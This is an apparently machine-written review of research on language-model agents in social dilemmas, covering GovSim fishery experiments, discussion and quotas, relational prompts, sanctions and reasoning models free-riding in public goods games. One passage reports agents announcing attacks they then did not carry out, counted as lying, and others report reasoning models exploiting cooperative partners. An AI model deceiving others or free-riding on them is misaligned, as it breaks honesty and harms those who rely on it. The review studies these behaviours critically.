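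van Erven and colleagues varied how abstractly the prompt expressed the universalization principle. They also tested a veil of ignorance, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own class, wealth, health or abilities. As Le Pargneux explains, nobody behind the veil can design principles that benefit only themselves. In GovSim, where all five agents have the same position, the veil has little to hide. It gives the agents a reason to prefer equal shares, but they still have to work out whether an equal share should be 10 tons or 20.

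According to van Erven and colleagues, older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer models coped better with implicit ones. This pattern fits Yuan and colleagues' 2026 results, in which Qwen3.5 agents nearly always sustained the fishery when the prompt told them to work out a division from the shared situation. Stating the limit therefore seems to matter most for models that would not calculate it unprompted.

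### Models that did not improve

Curvo and colleagues also ran their fishery replication with the added sentence. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B emptied the lake in the first month with or without it. Their overfishing evidently had some cause besides not knowing the sustainable limit, since they still took too much when the prompt included it.

At the other extreme, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already survived all twelve months, and only GPT-4o had much room to catch more. Its catch rose from 71 tons to 116, close to the original study's result.

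The sentence made the largest difference to models between these extremes. GPT-4o-mini's survival time rose from 1 month to 12, and its agents caught the full 120 tons each. GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B also survived every run. Mistral-7B improved from 1 month to 6.7 but never completed a year, and Qwen2.5-0.5B gained only one month.

Curvo and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B as doing worse with the sentence, but their figures show its average survival rising from 1 month to 7.7, with one of three runs lasting the full year.

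### Four tests of separate skills

Piatti and colleagues also tested the models outside the game. Each model answered 150 problems of each of four types, with different starting stocks and no other agents to talk to. The fishery versions work like this:

- **Simulation dynamics:** The model predicts next month's stock if the lake holds N tons and each of the five fishers catches M. The correct answer is max(0, min(100, 2(N − 5M))). With 80 tons in the lake and catches of 10, it is 60 tons.
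- **Sustainable action:** The model chooses its own catch. Any amount up to the sustainable limit counts as correct.
- **Sustainability threshold with an assumption:** The model calculates the most that each fisher can catch without reducing next month's stock, assuming that everyone catches the same amount.
- **Sustainability threshold with beliefs:** The model does the same calculation without that assumption, so it has to form its own view of what the others will do.

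The team then compared the models' average test scores with their average survival times in the three versions of the game. R², the share of the variation in survival times that a straight-line relationship with test scores accounts for, was 0.69 for simulation dynamics, 0.92 for sustainable action, 0.76 for the threshold with the assumption and 0.82 for the threshold with beliefs. Piatti and colleagues conclude that poor foresight explains most of the failures.

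The fishery scores of individual models are less tidy:

| Model | Predicts next stock | Chooses sustainable catch | Finds limit, with assumption | Finds limit, without assumption | Months survived in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 4% | 100% | 76% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 1% | 61% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen-72B | 66% | 15% | 67% | 28% | 3.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 78% | 45% | 94% | 66% | 6.6 |
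| Claude-3 Opus | 50% | 35% | 98% | 71% | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 53% | 97% | 100% | 12.0 |

Llama-3-70B always calculated the limit correctly when told to assume equal catches, but when asked how much it would catch, it stayed within the limit only 4% of the time. It could calculate the limit but did not use it to choose a catch, which may be why the added sentence stating the limit helped it so much in the fishery.

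### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

The test of sustainable action has the highest R² of the four, 0.92, but provides the least evidence about foresight. It has the same rules as the game and nearly the same question in the same words, so with 100 tons in the lake it is effectively the first month of the simulation. A model that chooses 20 tons in the test will probably choose 20 in the game and deplete the lake. The correlation therefore mainly shows that models make similar choices when they face the same decision twice. A model that understood the danger but took too much anyway would also fail both times.

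The other three tests measure calculation more directly, but their scores also rise with general ability. A more capable model tends to be better at arithmetic, following long instructions and keeping track of a conversation. Any of these could help a group survive, so a test unrelated to fishing might also predict survival. It is hard to separate these abilities with only 16 models. The models are also not independent cases, because they come from only five families, and models in the same family share much of their design and training. Groups of most models collapsed almost immediately, so much of the relationship depends on a handful of successful models.

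Some results don't fit the overall pattern. In the pollution version, Claude-3 Opus calculated the limit correctly in 100% of problems with the assumption and 99% without it, yet its groups collapsed in the first month of every run. Llama-3-70B scored 97% on both tests and did no better in the game. Both models were poor at predicting the next state of the river, scoring 11% and 12%, so they may have lacked foresight in that narrower sense. But some of these errors may come from the published question, which asks how polluted the river will be, while the formula for the correct answer gives the share of clean water.

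Adding the sentence comes closer to isolating a cause than comparing different models does, because the same model plays with and without it. The results show that stating the limit can prevent collapse, but not that ignorance of the limit caused the collapse, since a direct order to take 10 tons might have worked just as well.

### Unable to foresee or unwilling to hold back

In the fishery, agents that empty the lake at once also fail at the selfish goal in their instructions, which gives some support to the view that models fail to see ahead. The added sentence does not change the payoffs, so an agent that did not care about future catches would have little reason to respond to it.

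The same behaviour has other possible explanations. An agent may understand how fish reproduce but rush to take them because it expects the others to do the same. A sustainable limit in its prompt may lead it to expect more restraint from them. Companies also train chat models to follow instructions, and a model may treat any limit in its prompt as an instruction. Stating the limit could then prevent overfishing without improving the model's foresight or concern for others.

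In a public goods game, better foresight can reduce cooperation, because a player earns more by keeping its tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models can become free-riders in this game. *Avalon-M1* (2026) makes it easier to separate skill from motive because it tracks one model over the course of training. Avalon-M1-Mini, which was trained towards a collective objective, contributed 81% of its tokens after 100 training steps but only 31% after 150. When the game included a punishment stage, it contributed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Since the model could contribute when it had a reason to, a lack of skill is a poor explanation for the drop.

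Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, remove the conflict of interest instead. They built an environment in which agents are told to help each other and lose nothing by doing so. If an agent still doesn't help, the reason can't be that helping would leave it worse off. A similar test in the fishery would reward every agent according to the group's total catch over the year. No agent could then gain at the others' expense, so a group that still emptied the lake would be much stronger evidence of poor foresight.

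## Discussion and quotas between harvests

In GovSim, the agents talk after every harvest, but no rule makes them keep their agreements. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and sending them does not reduce the sender's payoff. In other experiments, agents vote on laws or sign contracts that the program enforces.

According to standard theory, nonbinding talk should have little effect in a social dilemma, where each member gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do. Suppose four players in the token game promise to contribute all their tokens. Each still loses 0.6 of every token it gives, so a selfish player would break its promise, and the others have no reason to believe it. Talk can help more in a game without a known end, such as the fishery. Patient fishers can sustain the fish stock under many different divisions of the catch, and they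 can agree on one by talking.

### Talk in human experiments

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested whether people could keep agreements about a shared resource when no outside authority enforced them. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could not talk but could penalise one another repeatedly. A third set talked once and could then penalise one another repeatedly. Talk alone reduced overuse and raised joint earnings, contrary to the prediction.

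The game was the one in which eight players divide tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the payoffs for a similar version by Eva Ebenhöh. Each player has 25 tokens. A token in the safe investment earns 5 cents. If the group puts X tokens in the pool, the pool pays 23X − 0.25X² cents in total, which the players share in proportion to what they put in. Each token in the pool therefore earns 23 − 0.25X cents, so every extra token lowers the return on all the others:

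| Tokens in the pool | Return per token | Group's gain over keeping everything safe |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (best for the group) | 14 cents | 324 cents |
| 64 (Nash equilibrium) | 7 cents | 128 cents |
| 72 | 5 cents | 0 cents |

A player can gain by breaking an agreement to limit the group to 36 tokens, or 4.5 each on average. If all eight players keep to it, each gains an average of 40.5 cents over the safe return. If one puts in 20 tokens while the others keep to it, that player gains 102.5 cents and the others' gains fall to about 23 cents each.

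Without discussion, investment in Ebenhöh's game rose and fell in pulses. EconPort reports that the most basic rule players described was to put more into the pool when it had paid better than the safe investment, and less when it had not. The pool pays better until it holds 72 tokens, so a group following this rule invests past the selfish equilibrium until the whole surplus disappears, as in Gordon's open fishery.

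Ebenhöh let some groups talk after the tenth round. A single discussion raised earnings for only a couple of rounds. Repeated discussion produced lasting cooperation, but groups achieved only 40% to 80% of the maximum. If those percentages refer to the surplus, the lower figure is about the same as the equilibrium, which yields 128 of a possible 324 cents. The quick decline after a single discussion suggests that talk does more than teach people the arithmetic, since they would hardly forget it within two rounds.

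People cooperate more after talking, even when they play only once and cannot punish a broken promise later. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that this is because talk activates social norms, such as keeping one's word, rather than because it makes people feel that they belong to a group. A later experiment with human participants, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that non-binding agreements were significantly more effective than letting participants punish one another, which did not increase cooperation.

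### GovSim without discussion

Piatti and colleagues tested the value of talk by removing the discussions. They did this for the four models that had sustained a resource in more than 10% of their original runs. The table shows average survival time and over-usage, first with discussion and then without it:

| Model | Fishery: months | Fishery: over-usage | Pasture: months | Pasture: over-usage | Pollution: months | Pollution: over-usage |
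|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 0% → 32% | 6.6 → 4.0 | 25% → 58% | 9.2 → 2.4 | 8% → 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 1% → 11% | 2.0 → 2.8 | 35% → 74% | 5.8 → 2.8 | 11% → 38% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 → 10.5 | 19% → 39% | 10.2 → 2.3 | 10% → 79% | 1.0 → 3.8 | 34% → 51% |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 10.2 | 29% → 26% | 3.2 → 4.4 | 57% → 25% | 3.6 → 3.0 | 56% → 54% |

The paper gives the effect of discussion on over-usage as 21% in its introduction and 22% in its main text. The simple averages of its detailed results are 24% with discussion and 45% without, a difference of 21 percentage points. The share of excessive harvests therefore nearly doubled without discussion, a larger change than "21%" might suggest.

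More over-usage did not always mean an earlier collapse. Without discussion, GPT-4o's agents exceeded the limit in 32% of their catches, yet their lake lasted the full year in every run. The 32% figure suggests that the calculation used each agent's equal share as the limit, despite the published formula. At most one of five agents can take more than half the stock in any month, so if the limit were the whole group's threshold, over-usage could never exceed 20% in a lake that survived. Under an equal-share limit, an agent that takes 11 tons from a full lake counts as over-using it even if another takes 9 and the stock is safe.

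The evidence that discussion prolongs survival is weaker. Averaged over all models and versions, groups without discussion lasted only one month less, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.109). In the fishery, no model's groups collapsed sooner without discussion, and two models' groups lasted longer. But average survival without discussion fell from 5.5 to 3.4 months in the pasture and from 4.9 to 3.0 months in the pollution version. Total catches hardly changed overall. The clearest effect of discussion was to keep individual agents close to an equal share, since equality fell by 4 points without it, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

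In the pollution version with discussion, Claude-3 Opus's agents used up all the clean water in the first month of every run, while without discussion their river lasted 3.8 months on average. Conversation cannot have caused the earlier collapse, because it happened before anyone had spoken. The prompt may have caused it. The standard fishery rules state that agents will be able to negotiate and persuade others each month, and an agent that expects a meeting may choose a different first harvest. Chance variation between runs could also explain the difference.

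### How agents arrive at a quota

In a sample fishery conversation that Piatti and colleagues attribute to GPT-4, the mayor first reports that four agents caught 10 tons each and Jack caught 9. John calculates that the total catch of 49 tons leaves 51 in the lake, which will be full again next month. He still worries that the group is "cutting it close" and suggests a collective limit. Kate agrees and proposes 40 tons a month for all five together, which she thinks might produce a healthier fish population.

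Kate's quota would leave 60 tons of fish in the lake instead of 51, reducing the group's catch by 9 tons. Next month's stock would be the same either way, because the lake holds at most 100 tons and 51 tons are enough to refill it. But the extra fish would give the group a margin for error, since one agent could exceed its share by 10 tons without reducing next month's stock. Piatti and colleagues observed this kind of caution particularly in GPT-4-turbo, which tended to argue for limits below the sustainable one.

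Agents remember a quota at the next harvest through the notes they write after each conversation. One published note records that the community agreed on at most 10 tons per person. Another is a reminder for John to think about a collective fund for lake conservation, which Jack had proposed. The game has no such fund, so agents can spend a meeting on plans they cannot carry out. They can carry out a quota because each agent already chooses how much to harvest.

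### What the agents talk about

To analyse the conversations, Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo assign each utterance to one of eight categories, which form three groups:

| Group | Categories | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Persuading others, seeking consensus, expressing disagreement | 62% |
| Information | Sharing facts, identifying problems, proposing solutions | 36% |
| Relational | Excusing one's behaviour, punishing others | 1% |

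These shares are plain averages over the four models and three versions. The negotiation share matches the 62% in the paper's introduction, but the main text gives 54% for negotiation and 45% for information. The 62% is the better figure to quote because it follows from the detailed results.

Neither figure is precise. One of the researchers labelled 100 random utterances by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo's category for 72. The groups are also hard to tell apart, since proposing a limit could count as information while urging others to accept it counts as negotiation.

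The mix of utterances varied more between models than the averages suggest. About 80% of GPT-4o's utterances were negotiation in every version. Qwen-110B's agents negotiated in 66% of their utterances in the fishery but only 20% in the pasture, where they mostly exchanged information. Qwen-110B also did worse in the pasture, but this does not show that more negotiation would have preserved it. The poor outcome may itself have reduced negotiation, since a group that has just stripped its pasture has little left to negotiate about.

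### Arithmetic, quotas and promises

Discussion can help a group in several ways that the GovSim test does not separate. An agent that has calculated the sustainable catch can tell the others. The group can also agree on how to divide the catch, which helps even if every agent can calculate the total. A full lake sustains 50 tons a month whether all five agents take 10 or three take 14 and two take 4, but it will not last if every agent takes 14 because it expects to be one of the three. An agent that has agreed to take 10 tons may also feel obliged to do so, or at least behave as if it did, particularly when the others will see its catch.

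The universalization sentence gives agents the arithmetic without a conversation, but agents given it could still talk. Running the same test without discussion would show how much talk adds once every agent knows the limit. With a suitable prompt, Yuan and colleagues' Qwen3.5 agents kept the fishery going for nearly the full year without talking. A capable model therefore does not need discussion, at least in self-play. Five copies of one model are likely to arrive at the same division independently, but five different models or five people might not.

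The effect of promises is harder to isolate. Piatti and colleagues noticed that a catch well above the limit caused concern among the other agents, and that the agent responsible usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. This looks like social pressure, but that impression comes from reading the conversations. They classified what agents said but did not compare each agreement with the catches that followed. GovSim can also keep individual catches secret. If agents kept to their quotas under that setting, fear of exposure could not be the reason.

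### Telling agents how they relate to one another

Agents may also cooperate more or less readily depending on how they regard each other. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) tested this by adding a description of the agents' relationships to the GovSim fishery prompt. Each stated relationship had a score of 1 or −1 and concerned one of three things:

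- **Attitude:** how favourably two agents regard each other, from hostility to affection.
- **Trust:** how much they believe each other's statements.
- **Influence:** how they respond to each other's opinions and proposals.

Every agent saw all the scores. In groups of three, the prompt described the relationship between every pair of agents. In groups of five, it sometimes described only four relationships, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, but all the agents could still talk to one another.

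The researchers ran each condition five times at a temperature of 0.8. They combined GovSim's measures into a score out of 100, with survival time, survival rate and low over-usage each counting for a quarter, and total gain and equality for an eighth each. The table shows how many points higher groups of three scored when all their relationships were positive than when all were negative:

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
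|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

A gap of about 80 points is close to the difference between five perfect years and five immediate collapses. Ten of the twelve differences have 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero. The other two, Qwen-3-32B's differences for attitude and influence, could be due to chance.

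Most of GPT-4.1's gap came from negative relationships lowering its score. In groups of five, it scored about the same with fully positive relationships as when the prompt didn't mention relationships. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, gained from positive relationships in several arrangements. With positive influence, it scored 41 points above its usual result in a chain but only 0.3 points above in a tree. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B gained in some arrangements and lost in others. Even neutral descriptions lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons among groups of three.

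The sample prompt tells the agent to make all its decisions in light of these attitudes, so an agent that overfishes beside a neighbour it supposedly resents may just be following instructions. The effect also does not depend entirely on discussion. In the paper's example of a first month, a group with some hostile relationships overfished before anyone spoke, while a fully friendly group divided a sustainable catch equally. The researchers did not measure whether agents later caught what they had promised to catch.

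Agents that agree too easily can agree on wrong answers. In a separate experiment, three different open-weight models debated multiple-choice questions. When the prompt changed their influence on one another from negative to positive, the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus rose from 34% to 77%, but the share of those agreements that were correct fell from 67% to 58%. A fishing group with the same tendency could agree to catch 12 tons each as readily as 10.

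### Announcements that agents did not follow

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said about attacks, rather than harvests, with what they did next. Twenty agents running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, each controlled industry and an army. An agent could attack its roughly five neighbours in a network and seize their industry. Polluting industry used up a shared biosphere, as did any military force that an agent did not offset with green industry. If the biosphere ran out within 40 turns, everyone lost. The prompt led the agents to believe that green industry could restore the biosphere, which in fact could only shrink.

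In most of the main runs, agents could announce whether they would attack on the next turn, and whom. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else. They compared about 18,700 announcements with the actions that followed:

| Announcement | Next action | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a named neighbour | No attack | Bluff |
| Attack on a named neighbour | Attack on a different neighbour | Diversion |
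| No attack | Attack | Backstab |

Without permission to lie, 44% of agents' announcements did not match their next action. When the prompt told agents they were allowed to lie, the figure rose to 65%. Diversions accounted for most of the increase, doubling from 17% to 34% of announcements. Backstabs made up only about 0.4% to 2%.

"Lie" may be too strong a word for many of these mismatches. Agents saw their neighbours' current forces each turn, so one that announced an attack could have had a good reason to drop the plan or choose a weaker target. The definition does not distinguish a change of plan from deliberate deception. The low backstab rate is a share of all announcements, including threats. The share of peaceful announcements that agents broke would show how reliable a promise of peace was, and it could be much higher.

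Announcements helped preserve the biosphere even though many were false. It ran out in 40% of runs without announcements and in 7% with them. But the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that announcements reorganised the conflict without reducing it. Some of the environmental benefit may have come from the fighting rather than from agreement on a quota, because battles destroy military forces that would otherwise use up the biosphere.

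A record of neighbours' past truthfulness also helped. No run with this record ended with the biosphere exhausted, compared with 13% of runs that had announcements but no record. Agents could use the record to be more selective about whom to believe. The overall rate of lying hardly changed, although backstabs became rarer.

Telling agents how much of the shared biosphere remained did not make them more careful. In a further test with five runs per condition, informed agents preserved 57% of a biosphere that started at 10,000 units, compared with 73% for uninformed agents. When it started at 2,000 units, it ran out in every run, whether or not the agents were informed. The paper's abstract says that informing agents reduces depletion, but these results show the opposite for the larger stock. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents consumed more freely once they knew that plenty was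 left.

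## Paying to reward or punish in a public goods game

GovSim agents can criticise a neighbour that takes too much, but they cannot fine it. Experiments on sanctions add a second stage to the token game. After seeing what everyone contributed, each player can pay tokens to raise or lower another player's payoff.

### Punishment among people

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) that people will pay to punish free-riders, and that this option can stop the usual decline in contributions. In a group that stays together, even a selfish player might pay to punish, because a free-rider who starts contributing will benefit the punisher in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter removed that motive in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) by changing the groups every round so that no two players met twice. Participants still punished, and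 contributions still rose.

Punishment does not help everywhere. Herrmann and colleagues found that participants in some places also punished people who had contributed more than they had.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had players choose between two groups every round. Members of one group could punish and reward each other, and members of the other could not. Players initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds 92.9% had joined the group with them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who adapted the experiment for language models, report that humans contributed an average of 18.3 of 20 tokens and gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

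A selfish player could have made the same move to the group with sanctions, because free-riders gain only where others contribute. Once most contributors have joined that group, a free-rider gains little by staying outside it.

### Who pays for enforcement

Sanctions create a second-order free-rider problem. If punishment leads a free-rider to contribute, everyone in the group benefits, including members who paid nothing towards the punishment. Enforcement is therefore a public good, and even a player who always contributes can free-ride on it by leaving the punishing to others.

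In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, a punishment token costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from its target. Suppose six of seven group members contribute all 20 of their tokens and one keeps everything. With a multiplier of 1.6, the project pays each member 1.6 × 120/7 = 27.4 tokens. The free-rider ends the first stage with 47.4 tokens, compared with the 32 it would have had by contributing, so it gains 15.4 by free-riding. Five punishment tokens would take away 15, slightly less than that gain, so it would take six, which remove 18, to make free-riding unprofitable.

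If the free-rider then contributes everything in the next round, each of the other six members receives 4.6 more tokens. A single member that paid for all six punishment tokens would recover the cost after two such rounds. The other five would gain 4.6 tokens a round without paying anything, so each member would rather someone else punished the free-rider. In the last round, punishment brings the punisher no later benefit.

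One theoretical remedy is to punish members who fail to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) applied a classic model of this idea to language-model agents in a diner's dilemma, where diners split the bill equally and each is tempted to order something expensive. Each agent followed an assigned strategy, and strategies spread through pairwise imitation. Without explicit punishment values, defectors took over by the second iteration. When each punishment took 3 from the target and 1 from the punisher, all the agents adopted a strategy that punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish them. The language model only carried out the strategies, which it did correctly every time, so the result confirms the older model but reveals little about whether an agent would choose to enforce a norm.

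### Seven agents and two institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left that choice to the models. Their experiment has seven agents, all running on the same model, and lasts 15 rounds. Each round has three decisions:

1. Each agent joins either the sanctioning institution or the sanction-free institution.
2. It receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its institution's project. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among that institution's members.
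3. In the sanctioning institution, each member sees the others' contributions and can spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient 1. A punishment costs 1 and takes away 3.

If everyone contributes everything and nobody uses sanctions, each agent gets 32 tokens from the project and keeps its 20 sanction tokens, for a total of 52. If everyone keeps everything, each has 20 + 20 = 40. Under the rules as written, members of the sanctioning institution receive the 20 sanction tokens, but a sample record shows an agent in the other institution keeping them too. The published payoffs also make sense only if agents in both institutions get these tokens, so joining the sanctioning institution brings no bonus.

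A reward moves a token from one agent to another at no loss to the group, while a punishment destroys four tokens. But the totals don't show that rewards have to be paid continually. In a full group of seven, an agent gives up 15.4 tokens by contributing everything, so the others must pay it about 16 tokens every round to make contributing worthwhile. A credible threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone complies.

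The incentive to free-ride also depends on how the agents divide themselves among institutions. An agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes in an institution with seven members, and 0.8 in one with two. An agent alone in its institution gets back 1.6, so even a selfish agent should contribute everything.

### Contributions and free-riding by model

The models date from 2024 and January 2025. The first four in the table are conventional chat models, and the other five are OpenAI reasoning models or versions of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as free-riding in any round where it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

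| Players | Mean contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% | near 0% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
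| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The human figures for institution choice and free-riding come from the final rounds, after people had time to change groups, while the models' figures are averages over the whole game. Llama-3.3-70B's 99.6% therefore shows that its agents joined the sanctioning group almost at once, without the early reluctance people showed, but not that they favored sanctions more than people eventually did.

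Over the 15 rounds, the groups followed four patterns. Contributions rose or stayed high in groups of the four conventional models. In o1-mini's groups, contributions fell to zero and the agents left the sanctioning institution. Agents using o3-mini at low and medium effort contributed about 10 tokens throughout, whatever happened. Groups of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and free-riding.

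The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* and its subtitle, which calls reasoning models free-riders, fit o1-mini and o1-preview well but not o3-mini at medium effort. The o3-mini agents never free-rode by the study's definition and always chose the institution with sanctions, but their problem was that they consistently gave only about half of their endowment.

### What the groups lost to punishment

The group that contributed most did not earn most. Under the published rules, the average payoff per agent in a round is

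40 + 0.6c − 4p

where c is the average contribution and p is the average number of punishment tokens that each agent assigns. Rewards cancel out because one agent's loss is another's gain.

Without punishment, GPT-4o's average contribution should yield 48.2 tokens, and its agents earned 48.1. Llama-3.3-70B's should yield 51.2, but its agents earned only 46.8. Punishment presumably accounts for the 4.4-token shortfall, which is more than a third of what the group gained by contributing. Llama's punishment-to-reward ratio is only 0.06 because its agents gave so many rewards, so the low ratio doesn't show that punishment was negligible.

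The loss was largest for o3-mini at high effort. Its agents earned 37.0 tokens a round, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o-mini's agents contributed more than GPT-4o's but earned almost 7 tokens less. They also earned less than o1-preview's, so the conventional models did not always earn more than the reasoning models.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the models' preference for rewards contrasts strongly with people's behavior, and they doubt whether the models understand deterrence. The preference was strong in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, but o3-mini at high effort punished almost as often as it rewarded, with 0.88 punishments per reward. An agent may also have a sensible reason to avoid punishing, if it has noticed that punishment destroys four tokens.

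### The reasons that agents gave

The agents justified every decision in writing, and GPT-4o sorted these justifications into 15 categories. In increasingly cooperative groups, 91.5% of the agents' explanations for their contributions cited cooperation and 0.1% cited exploiting others' contributions. In groups where cooperation broke down, the figures were 28.1% and 28.3%.

Cooperative agents still cited maximising payoffs in 84.5% of their explanations, more often than defecting agents did. One Llama-3.3-70B agent wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong unless rewards make up the difference, because an agent in a full group gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes. Some agents may therefore cooperate because they fail to notice the dilemma. A written explanation is weak evidence of what produced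 a choice, but this one at least shows that a group can cooperate while its members misread the incentives.

In tests with different rules, neither model responded to the incentives as a careful calculator would. Llama-3.3-70B's agents still contributed about 94% of their tokens when the multiplier changed from 1.6 to 1.2 or 2.5, and they did almost the same when punishment was weaker or cost more. o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens at a multiplier of 2.5, although contributing cost less. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 46% and left Llama-3.3-70B's contributions unchanged.

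### How much the experiment can bear

Each of these variations was run only once. The main experiments with o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were also run only once each, because one run with o1-preview cost about $55. The "unstable" pattern therefore rests on two games. The other models had five runs each, which is enough to distinguish Llama-3.3-70B from o1-mini but not to rank the models in between.

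Because the game was anonymous, an agent could punish a free-rider in one round but could not see whether that agent contributed more in later rounds. The agents also could not build reputations or talk to each other, so they may have cooperated less than the same models would in a team with stable names and messages.

The models in the experiment are no longer current, and the effect of sanctions varies across other models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the option to punish did not raise the contributions of Qwen 2.5 agents, although it does raise people's. It is also risky to attribute the difference between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini to reasoning, because the two models come from different companies and differ in much of their training.

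### The same models with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, made a closer comparison using four pairs of models. The two models in each pair came from the same company, but only one reasons at length before answering. Each model played six one-shot games 100 times. In the public goods game, four players each hold 100 points and either contribute them all or keep them. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the four players, so each contributor gets back 50 points from its own contribution of 100.

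The other two cooperation games involve two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each decides whether to give its 100 points to its partner, who then receives 200. In the dictator game, one player simply decides how much of its 100 points to give away. The table shows the results without and then with reasoning:

| Model pair | Public goods: contributed | Prisoner's dilemma: gave | Dictator game: share given |
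|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash → Flash-Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet → extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in all twelve comparisons, but by very different amounts. Claude-3.7-Sonnet still contributed in 93% of its games with reasoning, so extended reasoning does not always turn a model into a free-rider. DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points even without reasoning. It had contributed reliably in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, though, where it could give part of its tokens, play again with the same group and choose an institution with sanctions.

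Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in a set number of steps. With one step, it contributed in 96% of games. The rate fell by about 60% when the prompt required five or six steps, and it was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced contributions by 58%, but this result is harder to interpret because the request may imply that the first answer was wrong. The result for reasoning steps doesn't have this problem and holds the model constant, so it is the best evidence in either study that reasoning itself reduces giving.

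The effect on punishment was less uniform. In one game, a participant takes points from another, and the model can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%. The rate fell less between the two Gemini models, from 100% to 81%, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more often than their non-reasoning counterparts. When the offender had cheated the model itself, all four reasoning versions punished less.

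Under standard theory, a selfish player in a single game with strangers should keep the points, so o1's choices there don't show a lack of foresight. A repeated game is a better test of whether reasoning also harms the model doing it. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four, in every proportion, for ten rounds, without revealing in the prompt how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures are consistent with the whole group's gain over keeping every point, a gain that can be at most 4,000.

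In groups of two o1 and two GPT-4o agents, the o1 agents earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But the GPT-4o agents contributed less and less over the rounds, and cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more than they did in all-o1 groups, but not enough to offset this decline. Someone choosing a model for one agent might prefer o1, but everyone in the group would be better off if nobody chose it.

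### Newer models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, mostly of a later generation: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price. Every combination of models played each game.

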